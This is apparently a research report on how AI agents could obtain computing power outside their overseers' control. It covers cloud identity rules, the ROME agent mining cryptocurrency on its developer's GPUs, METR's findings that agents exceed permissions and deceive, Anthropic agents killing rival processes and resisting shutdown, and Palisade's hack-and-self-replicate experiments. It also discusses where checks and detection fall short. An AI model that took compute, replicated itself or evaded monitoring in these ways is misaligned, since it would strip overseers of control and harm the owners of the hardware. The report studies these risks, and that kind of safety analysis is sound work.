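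The proposal had not become law by March 2025, the date of the copy used for *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI policies. Trump had revoked Biden's order that January, which removed the legal basis for the training reports and for the duty to make foreign resellers check their customers. The duty to verify direct customers came from the 2021 order instead.

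### The chip rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department has since adopted a different kind of customer check in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them.

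*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that before this change, the Bureau of Industry and Security had treated cloud computing as outside its export controls since 2009. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore legally rent one in another country.

The rule would do little against a small group of rogue agents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each value. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or 95 machines with eight each, which could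 run nearly 24,000 agents at 250 per machine.

Even above the threshold, the restriction depends on where a customer company has its headquarters and who owns it, so an agent posing as a small firm in a country without an embargo would not trigger it. The agent might still fail the checks, because a data centre that has to find out who owns its largest customers may notice that the firm doesn't exist. The rule could also change, since the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served the affected companies have 90 days from the start date to get a licence.

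In 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered cloud providers to record their customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers and keep them for at least five years. Unlike the American proposal, the order did not single out foreign customers.

### Arguments over identity rules

The companies and groups that commented on the early American plans generally supported checks on new customers, but disagreed about whether they would work. Some thought hackers were too good at avoiding identity checks for any rule to be effective. Parks and Automated Libra give this objection some support, since both opened accounts under false details. But a check can be useful without stopping everyone. Automated Libra depended on opening accounts by the thousand, and even a mediocre identity check would have been difficult to pass 130,000 times. Parks needed only a few accounts, so stopping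 him would have taken a much better check.

AI agents may be easier to stop than human criminals, at least if agents still do as badly as they did on RepliBench's mock identity check. Unlike an agent, a human criminal has a face and a genuine identity document to start from.

Most commenters expected the rules to burden providers. The Bureau estimated that its proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure covers a core group of cloud providers, and the higher one adds every American telecommunications reseller, most of which probably don't sell cloud computing. Nearly all of these resellers have 500 employees or fewer. To reduce their costs, the Bureau would have let them adopt the identity programme of the provider whose services they resell. It would also have exempted providers with an approved programme to prevent abuse.

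Some commenters also worried about privacy and wanted assurances that the rules would be consistent with European and Californian data protection law. Providers would have had to keep identity records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account. Such records help investigators, but thieves also target them, and honest customers would bear most of that risk. The Bureau proposed limiting access to employees who needed the records. Two years may be too short, since prosecutors charged Parks more than two and a half years after his fraud ended.

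Some commenters also warned that American providers would lose customers to foreign ones, though they were objecting mainly to a related power to cut off particular foreign customers or whole countries. Identity checks could have the same effect, because the proposal did not cover foreign companies or even the foreign subsidiaries of American ones. An agent turned away in the United States could try any of them. This gap matters more for an agent that uses an API and needs only a cheap server than for one that needs the newest GPU machines, which fewer companies rent out.

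A strict billing limit would stop people like Parks without any identity check. The best argument for legally requiring identity checks is that the rule would also cover customers who pay in advance and cause no complaints, whom providers have little commercial reason to check.

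## Taking the developer's own computing power: the ROME training run

An agent can also get compute by using machines its developer has already paid for. In December 2025, a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent it was training had used some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The account takes up two paragraphs of a long technical paper, *Let It Flow* (Weixun Wang et al., 2025). The incident is one of the few published cases of an agent diverting real GPUs to a task nobody had given it.

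Most of the paper describes the team's software for training agents and ROME, the model the team trained with it. At 30 billion parameters, ROME is small enough to run on a single H100. Part of its training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. During each attempt, called an episode, the model writes a command, known as a tool call. The software runs the command in a sandbox, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. Many of ROME's tasks were programming jobs, which the software scored by running tests on the finished code.

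### Matching the alerts to the agent

The first sign of trouble came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which filters traffic between networks and is separate from the training software. Early one morning, it flagged a burst of rule violations by the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team assumed it had an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs.

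The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent made tool calls and ran code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the calls that led to the traffic. In one case, the agent had opened an unauthorised connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer, which could have given whoever controlled that computer access to the cloud machine. The team also found that GPUs assigned to its work had been used to mine cryptocurrency.

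The logs are better evidence than the timing. The team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. If a thousand agents each spent 15% of their time running code, about 150 of them would be doing so at any moment, so every alert would coincide with some agent's tool call by chance. The timing is much stronger evidence if the team also matched each alert to a particular machine, but the team doesn't mention this in its account of the incident.

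The team concluded that the agent had acted without instructions, since no prompt asked for mining or an outside connection and the tasks required neither. They called the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. They then sorted the problems in their logs into categories and created new training examples. Many were ordinary tasks with a security trap added, paired with a solution that avoided it.

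### What the team did not disclose

The team's account omits the amount mined, who held the wallet that received the coins, how long the mining lasted, and how the agent's code reached a GPU. The team's software uses separate workers to run the model and the sandboxes, and most programming tasks don't need a GPU. The software can also restrict each sandbox's network access, but the team did not say whether those restrictions were active at the time.

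The agent may not have been ROME. The two paragraphs refer only to "the agent", and they appear in a part of the paper about preparing training data. The team produced some of that data with other models, including Anthropic's Claude and a much larger model from Alibaba's Qwen family. But the team matched the alerts to records of reinforcement learning, which suggests that the agent was ROME or an early version of it.

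The proceeds were probably small if the mining stopped when each episode did. *Let It Flow* mentions that this stage of training can last hundreds of seconds. Ten minutes on one H100 would cost about 49 cents at late-November 2026 prices. Charles Parks, who defrauded two cloud providers in 2021, mined about 28 cents of cryptocurrency per dollar of computing. At that rate, the agent would have earned 14 cents in those ten minutes. Thousands of such episodes, or a mining program that kept running afterwards, would have cost the team far more. The team wrote that the mining raised its costs but gave no figure.

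### Did the agent want money?

The incident became widely known in March 2026, and some reports added a motive. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the agent "apparently decided on its own" that more computing resources and money would help it complete its tasks. The team described no such reasoning and quoted nothing the model had written. The Block seems to have inferred the motive from the word "instrumental", which can describe a step an agent chooses as a means to its goal. But the team wrote of instrumental side effects, and side effects are normally unintended.

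The motive also makes little economic sense. Mining uses up compute, so it would have worsened an agent's shortage of compute. To benefit from the money, the agent would have had to keep the wallet's key and find a way to spend the coins, probably after the episode had ended and it had moved on to another task in a fresh sandbox. Coins also don't count toward the score on a programming task graded by tests.

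Reinforcement learning could still have encouraged the mining by accident. If an agent started a mining program in an episode and also passed the tests, the training might have made the mining more likely along with the steps that helped. This could explain why the behaviour recurred, but not why it first happened.

The agent may also have run malicious code written by a person. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and some of its other tasks from developer forums. Any of these could have contained a hidden mining program or hidden instructions to install one. Either way, the logs would show that the agent started the call, as the team reported. Human criminals who attack servers also commonly run mining programs, explore the internal network and set up a way back in. The prompts contained no request for any of this, but that doesn't rule out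 malicious code, because the instructions would have been in the files.

The team knew about such attacks, since its new training examples included malicious files planted in code repositories, but it didn't mention checking whether one had caused the incident. The explanation it considered first, an intruder acting independently of the agent, is harder to reconcile with the logs. An employee mining on the side is also harder to reconcile with them, unless that person was working through the agent.

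The wallet's address could settle much of this. If investigators had linked it to earlier thefts, malicious code would be the obvious explanation. If the agent had created the wallet itself and saved the key, that would be much stronger evidence of a plan to earn money. The agent might also have copied an example address from a manual, and then it could never have collected the coins. On the published evidence, malicious code or an accident of training is at least as likely as a plan to earn money.

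Other press reports also went beyond the paper or contradicted it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the researchers had put tighter restrictions on the model, but the team's account describes only new training data. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reported that alarms went off and ROME "was stopped", but the paper describes recurring alerts and does not explain how they ended. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* stated that the behaviour did not appear during training, but the alerts came from the training servers. The team had said that its graphs of training progress were not what first revealed the problem. Neither Alibaba nor the team immediately answered questions from Axios or The Block.

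### Easy to reach, hard to keep

Whatever caused the mining, it required no payment card, identity document or GPU quota, and the developer had already reserved the chips. If such an agent wanted to run copies of itself, it might not need to move its weights over the internet either, since the company's machines already hold them. It would also have access to much more compute than a new cloud customer could get. One per cent of a cluster of 10,000 H100s is 100 GPUs, which would cost about $215,000 a month to rent at late-November prices.

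But the compute belongs to the developer, which can end the program, wipe the disks or switch off the machines without asking another company or a court. Parks twice returned to a cloud provider within a day of a suspension by using a new account, but an agent removed from its developer's machines has nowhere to run unless it has already obtained compute elsewhere.

Owners can use their control over the hardware to stop an agent only once they know it is misusing that hardware. The ROME team at first misread the warnings it received, so the agent's behaviour continued into further training runs. The warnings also depended on network traffic, which cryptocurrency mining normally produces because the program has to exchange data with other computers. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about whether the team would have found a program that used the GPUs without producing such traffic.

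### METR's assessment of four AI companies

The ROME team discovered its agent's misuse of its machines without looking for it. METR deliberately investigated whether agents at four of the largest AI developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR published the results in May 2026 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

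In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. They could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

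METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely exceeded their permissions or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. METR published this about ten weeks after the ROME story reached the press, so it apparently did not consider the mining an example of such an action.

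The assessment has two important weaknesses. Companies could withdraw secretly, so a fifth company with worse results could have dropped out. METR also let participants remove private information, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. These concessions helped METR get access that no outside evaluator had had before, but they make the report more useful for learning what agents could do than for comparing the companies.

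The findings are also getting old. The assessment ended on 16 March, and METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grew more than fourfold between mid-March and early December. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day intrusion at Hugging Face. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

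### The 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR scored each case for deception and for "overreach", which includes acquiring or using resources that the agent was not supposed to have.

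Some of the incidents were nearly as severe as setting up a minimal rogue deployment. But the agents appeared far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR also found that routine monitoring could have caught every case, but it acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse ones.

ROME does not appear to be in METR's collection, since all the public cases there come from Anthropic and OpenAI. METR included only incidents described in enough detail, and the two paragraphs on ROME, which came without a transcript, may not have met that standard.

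Thirteen of the cases come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes an episode in which someone asked this model to end one evaluation job and it shut down others as well. This would have freed some compute, but IST doesn't describe the model using it. The episode shows an agent exceeding its authority over a company's machines, but doesn't necessarily show it gaining any of them for itself.

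### Agents competing for the same machines

Some agents at Anthropic did gain from stopping other programs. The company had set several Mythos 5 agents to work on maths problems and accidentally let them share files, tools and a limited allowance of API calls. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, agents shut down others that were using the same resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Anthropic did not explain how the agents did this. It considered the behaviour consistent with taking destructive actions to reach a goal that people had set.

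The agents competed for compute without being asked to, but they were dividing an allowance that Anthropic had already given them. An agent could increase its share by shutting down a rival, but this would not increase the total, and Anthropic could still end all of them at once.

A deliberate experiment produced a similar conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which Claude agents on a shared computer system had to rewrite the same program in different programming languages, without knowing at first that the others existed. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that within four hours of noticing one another, the agents had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose and begun killing each other's processes. Their incompatible instructions are enough to explain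 the fight, without any wish for more compute.

In the August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, not to the agents that shut each other down. The risk report lists eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, including a persistent rogue deployment inside the company and a model copying itself out and operating independently. Anthropic argued that it would probably catch either of these and limit the harm.

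The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted that Anthropic would probably detect a rogue deployment as large and lasting as the one it had defined, but was not convinced that it could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. Anthropic had also not noticed that its models were breaking into real organisations during tests until it searched its old records. This is a fair objection to relying on detection, and it is stronger for a model that has copied itself out. If Anthropic is late to discover a rogue model inside the company, it still controls the machines.

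### Extra copies in a cloud cluster

Accidents like these can't show how often agents would take extra compute. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) studied this question by testing 21 models. The researchers gave agents realistic jobs in a cloud environment, such as adjusting the number of running copies of a service as demand changed. They didn't tell the agents to replicate for their own sake. Some scenarios put the agent under pressure, such as a threat of termination.

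The researchers measured how often an agent created more copies than the job required, and how many extra copies it made. They combined these measures into a risk score and treated anything above 0.5 as unsafe. More than half the models exceeded that level under pressure. This is a share of models, not of runs, so agents did not necessarily make unauthorised copies half the time.

Extra copies are also weak evidence of an attempt to survive. If demand requires four copies and an agent starts six, it may have miscalculated or left a safety margin. The excess is more worrying when it grows in response to a threat of termination, since the threat doesn't change how many copies customers need.

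In either case, the agent was using permissions that came with its job. It didn't have to pay for the extra machines or prove its identity, but it couldn't start more copies than the cluster's owner allowed. A fixed limit on copies would therefore contain the agent whether it had miscalculated or was trying to survive, even if the owner couldn't tell which.

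## Palisade Research's self-copying experiment

An agent can also try to break into computers, in which case the main barriers are security and detection. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported what Palisade believes was the first test in which an AI agent broke into a computer and set up a working copy of itself there without human help.

Palisade built the targets itself. In most runs, the agent and its target ran in separate environments on the same GPU server. The target hosted a web application with one deliberate weakness that was easy to exploit. Palisade named the target in the prompt and told the agent to break in and install a copy, but didn't reveal the weakness. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered a request, even if it couldn't go on to attack another machine.

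### Results by model

Only the open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of Claude and GPT, so Palisade asked those models to install Qwen3.5-122B instead, as Min (2026) explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*. If Anthropic had closed Palisade's account after a successful Claude run, Claude would have stopped, but the Qwen copy on the target would have kept running, though it is less capable than Claude.

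The table covers 618 of Palisade's more than 1,000 runs, all against the same target.

| Model | Copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
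| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Palisade's headline figures exclude refusals. That is reasonable for measuring ability, especially for open-weight models, which people can train to stop refusing. But an agent spreading on its own would need each copy to accept the instruction it received, and Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of these runs. Its refusals were also erratic, with none in 114 runs against a second target and 327 in 421 runs against the third group of targets.

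Its success rate, again without refusals, fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. These figures are rough because most of the samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate between about 22% and 47%. It tied with GPT-5.4 at 33%, but the two results are hard to compare because the models used different software and GPT-5.4 had to install a much larger model. Still, Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100, a GPU from 2020, and needed no AI company's permission.

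The most widely repeated result is that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The 6% is for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and the 81% is for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Palisade gave both models the same test, so the improvement is real, but neither model was copying itself. Most of the gain came between Opus 4.5, which scored 16%, and Opus 4.6.

Better hacking doesn't explain that gain, because Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run they didn't refuse. They usually failed afterward, when they tried to get the Qwen model working on the target. Opus 4.5 started the program that runs the model in 26 of its 37 attempts, but the model answered a request in only six of those 26. The AI Security Institute had found the same weakness in RepliBench, where models did worst at setting up copies on new machines.

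Some of the remaining failures may be easy to fix. Palisade attributes many of them to file transfers that timed out, or to agents that reached the limit on how much text they could process at once. Palisade had not tuned its software for any of the Qwen models or trained the models for the task.

### Four machines in four countries

Success inside one server might not carry over to separate computers, so Palisade also rented GPU machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first machine. The agent broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and passed the prompt on to it. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different weakness, and nobody intervened.

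The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine. Palisade then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working and able to attack again.

This is a single run, so it shows that such a chain is possible but doesn't establish a success rate. If the model had a 33% chance at each machine and only one try, it would complete three steps about 4% of the time. With three tries at each machine, that rises to about 35%. For Qwen3.5-122B, the three measured rates multiply to about 0.1%. The chance of success depends heavily on how often a failed agent can try again, which on a real network depends on whether anyone noticed the first attempt.

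The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports Palisade's point that crossing borders was no harder for the agent than moving within one region, while authorities would have to work across several jurisdictions to shut it down. The concern is fair, but in the experiment Palisade controlled all four machines as a single customer and could switch them off.

### The Fudan University claims

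Headlines about AI copying itself had appeared well before 2026. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether two open-weight models could copy themselves. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did so in nine.

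The researchers instructed each agent to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". They had supplied that device, which had eight A100 GPUs and room for two full copies. The agent had to work out which files it consisted of, copy them and start a second instance, which sometimes took more than thirty steps. One agent shut down its own model by mistake, and in another trial Llama started a dummy server and treated it as the copy's model.

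A follow-up covering more models, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including one with only 14 billion parameters. In an extra scenario, some agents copied themselves without being told to, after learning during another task that people planned to shut them down. But the definition of self-replication still required only a copy on a device that the system "has access to".

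The Fudan results are good evidence that, by early 2025, fairly small models could install and start other copies of themselves. They provide almost no evidence about acquiring compute, because the agents already had the machine, the GPUs and the right to use them. Palisade added the step of getting into a machine, but tested it only on machines prepared for the purpose.

### Planted flaws and absent defenders

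Palisade concedes that its targets were easy. They had no intrusion detection, no limits on repeated requests and no other protective layers, and they exposed login details in a way that real web applications rarely do. Palisade responds that AI hacking skills are advancing anyway, and that its contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the 81% figure can't be used to estimate an agent's chance of taking over a real company's server.

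The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, which introduces an interview with Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, notes that the open-weight models of the time could exploit known weaknesses but could not yet find new ones as Claude Mythos Preview does. An owner who installed security updates promptly would have removed many of the weaknesses they could exploit. Palisade expected open-weight models to catch up soon. The intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face two months later provides much more useful evidence about defended systems than this test does.

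### Finding a GPU

Every target also had a suitable GPU, and Palisade told the agent where to find it. Palisade considers this the biggest gap between its experiment and the real world. It thinks the main bottleneck for a spreading agent would probably be finding GPU servers that it can both reach and break into, which the experiment did not test. Palisade expects this to get easier as capable models get smaller and more companies install GPUs.

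Those GPUs would also need enough unused memory. Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 GB of an A100's 80 GB. If the owner's program already fills that memory, the agent must either give up or stop the program, and the owner would probably notice if it stopped. Palisade had rented its machines for the experiment, so the agent didn't have to displace another customer's work.

An agent could try to do without GPUs. Zhou and Freeman showed that small models might spread across TV boxes and similar devices, although Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that their tests left out some security steps. The bigger limitation is that such devices provide little computing power. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese report on the research, two million hijacked devices would match about 40 H100s. An agent would need to hijack about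 50,000 devices to replace each H100, and all two million would provide computing worth about $86,000 a month at late-November prices. Such a network might be very hard to shut down, but a few stolen servers would be much more useful to the agent.

### Visible traffic

The files for Qwen3.5-122B come to about 119 GB, which would take about 16 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit connection. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts think moving that much data around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate this way because it needs too many resources.

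Palisade agrees that large transfers and unusual GPU use are detectable in principle, but says that both are routine at companies that work with AI models, and that the copies differed enough from one another to make automatic detection harder. It also argues that a new copy every 30 to 60 minutes would outpace human investigators, citing a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

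The reply is strongest where GPUs are most common. An AI company may well move 119 GB many times a day. The same transfer from an ordinary office's web server would stand out, but that server probably has no GPU worth taking. The objection about size is right for the largest models, which need a whole machine with eight GPUs, but it is much weaker for a model that fits on one GPU.

Watkins and Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an AI specialist at HIM Business School, thought the experiment showed a new form of a familiar threat. Casanova-Mazet called the agent "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Watkins was more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents escaping on their own. Palisade's paper covers both possibilities, so his disagreement with it is mostly about emphasis.

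### 13,000 copies in twelve hours

Palisade also built a public simulator that uses its results to project how an agent would spread without limit. In one simulated scenario, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The Decoder reports that the simulator uses the measured times and success rates, and that Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

A simple calculation gives about the same number. Suppose every copy attacks one new machine every 45 minutes, the middle of Palisade's range, and succeeds 81% of the time. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 1.81 each round. Twelve hours contain 16 rounds, so one copy becomes about 13,000 (1.81^16).

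The calculation assumes that each copy is as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. In the experiment, Opus installed a weaker Qwen model, so its 81% success rate applied only to the first step. Sixteen rounds would produce about 100 copies at Qwen3.6-27B's rate of 33%, and two or three at the 6% that Qwen3.5-122B managed on its hardest targets. An agent could reach 13,000 copies at Opus's rate only if it had stolen the weights of an equally capable model, or if an open-weight model had caught up.

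Running 13,000 copies also requires 13,000 vulnerable machines with free GPUs. Palisade ran Qwen3.5-122B on two H100s, so 13,000 copies of that model would need the equivalent of 26,000 H100s, which would cost about $77,000 an hour to rent. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Palisade acknowledges that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and many of those will have no weakness the agent can exploit.

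Spread was much slower in a test with a limited number of machines. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an agent built on an open-weight model into an isolated network of 33 machines, all with planted weaknesses. Over 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. At the simulator's pace, it would have made 20 copies in under four hours. The agent used a weaker model than Opus, which accounts for part of the difference, but it also faced no defenders, and the researchers had not designed it to hide.

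Growth in the simulator also depends on how long each copy survives, because the average copy has to make more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. A copy that lasts a day can make 32 attempts at 45 minutes each. Even with Opus's 81% success rate against suitable targets, at least one attempt in 26 would have to reach a vulnerable machine with a free GPU. Palisade cites a detection time of ten days, and if copies lasted that long, one attempt in 259 would be enough.

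Ten days may be too long for a model running on someone else's GPU, because the GPU is expensive and its owner wants it back. But owners would have to find nearly all the copies, since a single remaining copy could start the growth again.

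## Hijacked cloud accounts and AI-run intrusions

Palisade expected a spreading agent's main problem to be finding GPU servers it could break into. Hijacking a cloud account avoids this problem, because whoever controls the account can start new GPU machines at the owner's expense. The owner has already passed the provider's checks and supplied a way to pay, and may have a large quota. Criminals have been taking over these accounts for years, so their results give a rough idea of what an agent with the same skills could get.

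### Eight minutes to full control

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion into a company's Amazon cloud account that the security firm Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025. The company had left a working credential in storage that anyone on the internet could read. Eight minutes after taking it, the intruder had administrator rights, which allow nearly any action in the account.

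The intruder then used nine AI models through Amazon's API, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1, at the victim's expense. Some of the Claude models required the customer to accept an agreement first, and the intruder accepted it on the victim's behalf.

GPU machines were harder to get. The intruder tried five times to start Amazon's machine with eight H100s, but Amazon had no capacity. A request for an older machine with eight A100s succeeded. That machine cost $32.77 an hour, or about $23,600 a month, but the intruder shut it down after five minutes, when it had cost the victim about $2.73. Brucato and Clark could not determine why the intruder shut it down.

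So scarcity blocked the larger machine, but neither security nor the company's quota, which evidently covered eight A100s, blocked the smaller one. Those GPUs had 320 GB of memory in total, enough for the 119 GB files of Qwen3.5-122B but not for Kimi K2.6.

The intruder had also prepared ways to return. A setup script would have left the GPU machine reachable without Amazon credentials, so changing the passwords might not have ended the access. The intruder planned something similar for the AI models but lost access to the account before carrying it out.

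A language model probably wrote some of the code. One script tried to download training software from an Anthropic repository that does not exist, and the intruder tried to enter accounts whose numbers were the digits in ascending or descending order. Brucato and Clark consider such mistakes typical of AI. They also found comments in Serbian, which suggest where the person behind the intrusion came from. The evidence doesn't show how many of the decisions that person made, so the eight minutes are the time a person and a model took working together.

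### The mining campaign of November 2025

Ordinary scripts can be almost as fast. *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, a December 2025 report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a cryptojacking campaign that began on 2 November. The attackers used stolen credentials that gave them nearly full control of several customers' accounts. They had mining programs running within ten minutes of entering an account. AWS attributes this to automated scripts and does not mention a language model.

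The attackers first checked the account's quota. They then set up 14 groups of machines, each of which requested 20 machines and could grow to 999, which would have totaled 280 machines at first and almost 14,000 at most. The quotas stopped the growth, so the attackers started machines one at a time until they had used up the rest of the quota. A quota limits how much an intruder can take but doesn't end the theft, and a company with a high quota has more to lose.

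Some of the groups requested GPU machines, including the type with eight A100s. These requests were for cheaper machines that Amazon can take back when it needs them, so an agent using them would have had to handle sudden interruptions. AWS does not disclose how many GPUs the attackers got.

They also changed a setting so that victims had to take an extra step before deleting the machines. This could disrupt software that automatically shuts down suspicious machines, though a person who knew about the setting could reverse it.

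AWS's detection service detected use of the credentials from unfamiliar networks, activity that was unusual for those accounts, and connections to known mining services. An agent running a language model would not connect to mining services, but the other two signs might still expose it. AWS calls the service highly effective, but this is hard to assess because AWS sells it and does not say how much the victims were billed or how long the miners ran.

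### What the victim pays and what the thief earns

Mining on a hijacked account earns the intruder much less than it costs the victim. The eight-A100 machine in the Sysdig case would have cost the victim $23,600 if it had run for a month. Charles Parks earned 28 cents for each dollar of computing he used through his fraudulent accounts, and at that rate the intruder would have earned about $6,600. At the rate of Automated Libra, which mined on free trials, the intruder would have earned $31.

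Neither rate applies exactly to the machine, because Parks mined Ether, which nobody can mine any more, and Automated Libra used ordinary processors. A GPU miner today would probably earn much less than Parks did.

Reselling access to AI models pays better. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a marketplace that sold unauthorized access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Thieves who stole $23,600 worth of API use and sold all of it at those discounts would take in $9,440 to $14,160.

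| How the thief makes money | Income from $23,600 of stolen computing |
|---|---|
| Mining at Automated Libra's rate | $31 |
| Mining at Parks's rate | about $6,600 |
| Reselling API access at a 40–60% discount | $9,440–$14,160 |

The resale price gives criminals a much stronger reason to look for AI credentials than mining gave them to look for ordinary cloud accounts. Cohen and Fogel set up decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions, averaging 972 a day. An agent searching for the same credentials would face many competitors. If one of them used a credential heavily, its owner would be more likely to cancel it.

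An agent with a little money could also buy access on this market instead of breaking into anything. At those discounts, the $250 of API use that a lightly used agent needs each month would cost $100 to $150, and the marketplace accepted cryptocurrency. But someone who buys from criminals has no protection against fraud. Anthropic found one reseller that charged for cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole its customers' credentials.

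### LLMjacking bills

Real bills from hijacked cloud accounts have been about as large as the published estimates. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that a thief could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day by using Claude 2, and over $100,000 a day with the newer Claude 3 Opus. Both figures are for the heaviest possible use of an account. MSSP Alert reported a case from the same period in which the victim owed $30,000 after three hours.

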